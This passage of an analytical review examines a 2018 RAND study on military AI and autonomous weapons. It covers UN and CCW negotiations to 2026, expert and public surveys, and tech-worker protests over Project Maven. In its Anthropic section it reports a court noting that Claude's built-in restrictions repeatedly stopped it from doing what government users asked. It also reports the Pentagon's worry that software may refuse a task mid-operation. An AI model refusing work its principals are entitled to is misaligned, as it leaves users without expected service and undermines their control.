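States could start by agreeing on how to review new weapons for legality and how to test them. The authors admit that this would be difficult because much of the research is classified. One starting point they suggest is guidance from the British organisation Article 36, whose reviews are meant to ensure "meaningful human control", the standard that the US delegation had rejected.

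Morgan and his coauthors also want American officials to follow the CCW talks closely, partly to gather intelligence. Chinese and Russian position papers may be cryptic, but they reveal something about plans the two governments seldom discuss in public.

France and Germany supported a political declaration in which leaders promise to develop and use military AI within stated limits. Morgan and colleagues cautiously welcome the idea, writing that declarations are "easily made and easily abandoned" but could encourage states to take further steps.

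### The forecast since 2018

The report predicted that states were unlikely to agree on a ban or other regulation in the near term. The first major US initiative afterwards was the non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, launched in February 2023 at a summit in The Hague. States that endorse it agree to review weapons for legality, test their systems, train operators and keep the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. More than 50 states have endorsed it, including Britain, France and Germany. Russia and China have not, so the declaration has done more to align friendly states than to build confidence between rivals.

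Meanwhile the treaty's supporters took the issue to the UN General Assembly, which can pass nonbinding resolutions by majority vote. Draft resolutions go first to its First Committee, which handles disarmament, and then to the full Assembly. Computer Weekly reported the first committee vote, held in November 2023 on a text that referred to an "urgent need" for international action. The following year's resolution set up talks in New York that were open to all states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). The table's counts for the full Assembly come from *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* for the first two years and from the official record, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), for the third.

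| Year | First Committee (for, against, abstaining) | Full Assembly (for) | US vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152 | For |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166 | For |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164 | Against |

The two resolutions that the United States voted for called for discussion, not a treaty. In 2025 the UN General Assembly went further and asked the CCW parties to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". This wording may partly explain why the United States changed its position, but Washington also had a new administration. Klare (2025) reported in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the two countries opposed two other resolutions on military AI on the day of the 2025 committee vote, so the shift went beyond autonomous weapons. In October 2026, 163 states supported another resolution on autonomous weapons, according to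 Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

At the experts' group in Geneva on 5 September 2026, 128 states agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Because the group works by consensus, the United States and Russia must at least have let it pass. The text partly addresses Russia's old complaint about definitions.

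The CCW's review conference in November had to decide what to do with that text. Deen (2026) reports in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, urged delegates to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Midway through the conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. That is far more than the 26 that supported a ban in 2018, although a binding instrument need not be a complete ban.

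Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) reports that the parties, who needed consensus, could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. On 21 November they decided instead to start drafting rules, with 2028 as the target, and left open whether the rules would be legally binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) blames the weak result on opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. The United States avoided a commitment to binding rules but did not stop the drafting.

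Eight years later, the forecast has held, and for the reason the authors gave. It was fairly safe, since it set no date for "near term" and a single objector could make it come true. In 2023, Guterres and the president of the ICRC called for a binding treaty by 2026, a deadline that states are about to miss. But Deen's "dead end" is too strong a description of the talks, which now have a drafting task and a target date.

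The old dispute over wording continues. Three days before the decision, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) called on states to preserve "meaningful human control". The drafters will have to choose that phrase, the American one, or a third, and any party can still block the result.

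## What experts, technology workers and the public said

In the RAND survey, 53 percent of American respondents wanted their government to help ban autonomous weapons, which American diplomats had resisted doing in 2018. Most respondents also supported military AI in general. Morgan and colleagues interviewed experts and followed protests in the technology industry, where engineers objected to a kind of software that the public barely minded.

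### What worried the experts

In the formal interviews, 13 of the 24 experts mentioned faster decisions as a possible benefit of AI in war, making it the most common answer. The most common risk was decisions made too fast, though only seven experts mentioned it. A commander who decides sooner than the enemy gains an advantage, but may also attack before anyone notices a mistake.

The experts defined AI differently and looked anywhere from 0 to 30 years ahead, so two of them who both worried about hacking might have been thinking of very different systems.

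Cronbach's alpha, the team's measure of consistency, works as follows. Suppose someone divides the list of benefits in half, counts how many each expert mentioned from each half, and checks whether the experts with high counts on one half also had high counts on the other. Alpha is roughly the average of that correlation over every possible way of dividing the list. The usual formula is:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − Σσᵢ²/σₜ²)

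Here k is the number of benefits on the list, σᵢ² is the variance of the answers on benefit i (1 for a mention, 0 for none), and σₜ² is the variance of the number of benefits each expert mentioned. If mentions of different benefits are unrelated, the σᵢ² values add up to σₜ², and alpha is 0.

The authors infer from the alpha of 0.75 for benefits, against 0.13 for risks, that the experts thought of the benefits more or less interchangeably and that one survey question might stand for all of them, though they add that this would need further study. The inference is weak because researchers normally use alpha for questionnaires in which everyone answers the same items, whereas these experts mentioned whatever came to mind. A high value may only mean that some people listed many benefits and others few. Talkative experts may not have raised the figure for risks as well, because the interview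 plan allowed ten minutes for both topics and anyone who dwelt on benefits had less time for risks. Nor does a low value mean that the experts disagreed, since someone who brings up hacking may be just as worried about an arms race.

The team also ran a factor analysis, which groups answers that tend to occur together, and found three loose groups of risks: dangerous errors and vulnerability to attack, a greater chance of war, and overconfidence in the results. Together they explained 46 percent of the variance. With so few interviews, the groups are at best a starting point for a larger study.

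On ethics, 11 experts feared that a machine would make a decision that a person should make, and nine feared that people would trust the machine too much. Five named no ethical risk. Requiring an operator to approve every attack would address the first fear but not the second, because an operator who trusts the machine too much will approve whatever it suggests.

Three experts were less concerned about defensive systems, but four said offence and defence could not be clearly distinguished. Pentagon policy relies on this distinction when it exempts some defensive weapons from senior review.

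The interviewers also asked some of the experts whether they knew of systems that the United States had not developed because of a perceived risk. Three said yes, six said no but could imagine such a case, and one did not know. These answers give only modest support to the report's view that the United States was holding back.

### Google and Project Maven

Some of the people who build AI had already publicly opposed autonomous weapons. In 2014 Clearpath Robotics, a maker of uncrewed vehicles, promised not to manufacture armed robots that remove people from the loop. A year later, AI and robotics researchers published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". By the time of the RAND study, almost 4,000 researchers, including Stuart Russell and Stephen Hawking, had signed it. They feared an arms race and a public backlash against military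 AI that would hold back peaceful uses of AI.

In the spring of 2018, more than 4,000 Google employees reportedly signed a letter asking the chief executive for a clear policy that neither Google nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology". They objected in particular to Google's work on Project Maven, which finds objects in drone imagery but does not attack anything. Google decided not to renew the contract.

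That June Google also published AI principles saying it would not build weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or surveillance tools that violated international norms, but would keep working with the military. Morgan and colleagues noted that these limits seemed to allow weapons aimed at equipment and many cyber weapons. Google had also offered its cloud services to US special operations forces. Other companies, such as Palantir, developed AI for the military without apparent misgivings.

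Morgan and his co-authors inferred from Google's withdrawal that there was "a deficit of trust" between the government and people whose help or support it needed. They advised the Air Force and the Pentagon to use regular surveys and direct discussions to find out what technologists, companies and the public were worried about. They also recommended that officials speak more about Directive 3000.09, be more open about testing, and emphasise that the military was mostly buying defensive systems and data analysis, not "killer robots".

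Regular surveys were a good idea, but the advice on outreach does not fit the protest that prompted it. Google's employees knew that Project Maven was data analysis and objected anyway, because they did not want to build technology for war at all. Telling them that the Pentagon concentrated on data analysis would have confirmed their complaint. The authors also say that one purpose of outreach is to avoid a backlash and the policy limits that might follow, which leaves little room for the possibility that the critics are right and the policy should change.

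### Surveys of technology workers

Four thousand signatures do not show what other engineers thought, so a later RAND project tried to find out with a survey. In the survey's recruitment plan, *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence*, Ryseff cited the petitions and walkouts at technology companies and their effect on the Defense Department. The Pentagon's Joint AI Center and Office of Net Assessment paid for the work, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Supporting Statement*.

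RAND published the survey results in 2022. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that RAND received 1,178 responses from software engineers at large Silicon Valley companies and defence contractors and from graduates of leading computer science departments. Most respondents were comfortable with a wide range of military uses of AI. But 71 percent were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised, and AI that recommended lethal force but left the decision to a person also caused significant concern.

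The RAND team found no "unbridgeable divide" between Silicon Valley and the Pentagon, according to *La inteligencia artificial (IA) es clave para el ejército de EEUU*, a reprint of the team's key findings. About a third of respondents at three Silicon Valley companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI, but nearly 90 percent of all participants thought military force was justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies. The lack of trust that Morgan's team had described was not limited to the Pentagon, since technology workers trusted the chief executives of technology companies almost as little as they trusted elected officials.

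Only 1.1 percent of the people invited took part. Ryseff told invitees that the Defense Department was paying for the study and would have access to the responses, although their names would stay confidential. Engineers who wanted nothing to do with the military therefore had an obvious reason not to respond. Many engineers in the survey were willing to accept military AI, but the results can't be used to estimate how many engineers refused to.

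CSET conducted its own survey of AI professionals in 2019, with 164 responses and a response rate of 1.4 percent. It asked whether they would work on Pentagon projects as well as whether they were comfortable with them. Thirty-eight percent were positive and 40 percent neutral, and 59 percent chose causing harm as the most convincing reason to refuse. Willingness to do the work is the more useful measure for the Pentagon, since an engineer may accept that the military needs a program and still not want to work on it.

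### From Google to Anthropic

Google itself moved closer to the Pentagon's position. In February 2025 it removed the pledges on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles.

The Pentagon's sharpest dispute of 2026 was with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic's contracts allowed national security work but prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept such a term, and it refused on 26 February. In March he formally declared the use of Claude in Pentagon systems a significant supply chain risk, and the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

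Two courts reached opposite conclusions about parallel designations. Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that in August a federal judge in California called the Pentagon's action "unlawful retaliation". According to Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, the Pentagon could stop buying Claude but could not forbid its contractors to do unrelated business with Anthropic.

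In September an appeals court in Washington voted 2-1 to uphold the Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic under a 2018 law on supply chain security. The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation already under way. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*).

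The Pentagon's concern is reasonable, because a commander cannot easily plan around software that may refuse a task halfway through an operation. But its approach was far from the patient trust-building that the RAND report had recommended. Publicising Directive 3000.09, as the report advised, would not have settled the matter either, because the directive permits autonomous weapons that pass its reviews. "Any lawful use" could therefore include the use that Anthropic's contract ruled out.

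### What the public accepted

The table gives eight results from the public survey by Morgan and colleagues, with the statements shortened. The means are on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement).

| Statement | Agree (%) | Disagree (%) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The military may keep investing in AI | 63 | 16 | 3.69 |
| The United States should work with other countries to ban autonomous weapons | 53 | 22 | 3.52 |
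| The military may use software to locate enemy targets | 87 | 6 | 4.26 |
| Missiles may find and destroy targets without human authorization | 17 | 70 | 2.20 |
| Such missiles may do so close to civilians | 15 | 72 | 2.13 |
| Armed autonomous drones may attack enemy combatants | 45 | 33 | 3.15 |
| The military may use autonomous weapons when the enemy is winning without them | 40 | 36 | 3.05 |
| The military may use autonomous weapons when the enemy is winning with them | 67 | 13 | 3.82 |

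The most unpopular idea in the survey was fake videos showing foreign leaders in compromising situations, which 76 percent of respondents rejected.

Respondents could consistently support both investment in military AI and a ban on autonomous weapons, since military AI includes much more than those weapons. In its findings and recommendations, the report cites public support for investment but omits that most respondents wanted a ban, although it discusses at length why a ban is unlikely.

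The authors also take the 87 percent figure as a sign that few Americans would worry about Project Maven. This is plausible, but the statement mentioned neither drones nor the possibility of error. Agreeing that the military may use such a program is also easier than agreeing to build it, which was the choice facing Google's employees.

Putting the missiles close to civilians raised objections by only about two percentage points, perhaps because most people had already rejected the missiles for attacking without authorization. Even Republicans and men, who were more open to autonomy, rated these missiles below the midpoint of the scale on average.

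In the RAND survey, support for banning autonomous weapons was, if anything, slightly weaker among respondents with military experience (a mean of 3.45) than among those with neither military nor government experience (3.53). Respondents with military experience were also clearly more willing to let missiles attack without authorization (2.88 against 2.13). The report wrongly states that they supported a ban more strongly than others did, and that this matches Charli Carpenter's 2013 survey. Carpenter's survey of 1,000 Americans did find greater opposition among those then serving, 73 percent of whom opposed completely autonomous weapons, compared with 55 percent of respondents overall.

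Respondents could write comments at the end of the survey, and more than 30 percent wrote over 100 characters. "Save lives" was the most frequent phrase in the authors' list of distinctive expressions, with 17 uses, while "without human intervention" and "slippery slope" appeared eight times each. One person wrote that "the final decision on missions and targeting must remain with humans".

### Would the public accept matching an enemy?

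Morgan and his coauthors conclude that people object to autonomous weapons but will accept them to avoid defeat, especially if the enemy is already using them. They cite this to support their advice that US forces be able to match an enemy's use of full autonomy.

The first half of the conclusion rests on a poor comparison between the 17 percent who accepted missiles without authorization and the 40 percent who accepted autonomous weapons in a losing battle. The first statement explicitly describes a missile whose attacks nobody authorizes, while the second refers only to "autonomous weapons". The difference could come from that wording rather than the prospect of defeat. The effect disappears with another baseline, since 45 percent accepted autonomous drones attacking enemy combatants when the statement did not mention a losing battle.

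The rise from 40 to 67 percent is better evidence, because the two statements differ only in whether the enemy is winning "with" or "without" autonomous weapons. However, each respondent could see both versions, and those who noticed the contrast may have felt that their answers ought to differ. The team could have avoided this by randomly giving each person one version. Some respondents may also have pictured machines fighting machines. Respondents were very willing to accept that elsewhere in the survey, where using a drone swarm to protect soldiers from an attacking enemy swarm received a mean score of 4.13.

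More importantly, the question did not mention full autonomy. The two percentages overlap enough that more than a third of respondents must have both rejected missiles that attack without authorization and accepted autonomous weapons against an enemy that used them. Some may have been willing to give up human control in an emergency, while others may have assumed that an operator would still approve each attack. The survey did not distinguish between these groups, so it does not show that the public would accept matching an enemy's full autonomy. Accepting a response in kind also does not imply opposing a treaty, since by the same arithmetic at least about a fifth of respondents supported both.

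Michael Horowitz, later the Pentagon official in charge of Directive 3000.09, had tested a similar idea in 2016 with a survey experiment on 1,043 Americans from the same website. Morgan and colleagues report that people became significantly more supportive of *developing* autonomous weapons if they feared that other countries or armed groups were doing so, or thought the weapons necessary to protect US troops. This is stronger evidence that a rival's behaviour matters, although developing a weapon to avoid falling behind is a smaller step than letting it kill without approval.

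A much larger survey in January 2026 varied the degree of human control more systematically. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) analysed answers that the polling company Ipsos collected from 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China. Respondents rated three non-lethal and three lethal uses of AI. In each set, AI either supported a human decision, acted with a human in the loop, or acted autonomously. Support fell as automation increased, and fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. This agrees with the RAND results on missiles and suggests that the aversion was not limited to users of one American website in 2018.

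Public opinion on this point is close to the limit that Anthropic had put in its contract, although none of the six uses covers whether a company or the government should set such limits. None mentions what an enemy is doing either, so they cannot directly test the RAND report's claim about escalation. One result gives that claim some support. Jungherr and colleagues had expected people who saw AI as risky to be less supportive of military AI, but these people were more supportive. The researchers suggest that some of them may see it as a strategic necessity.
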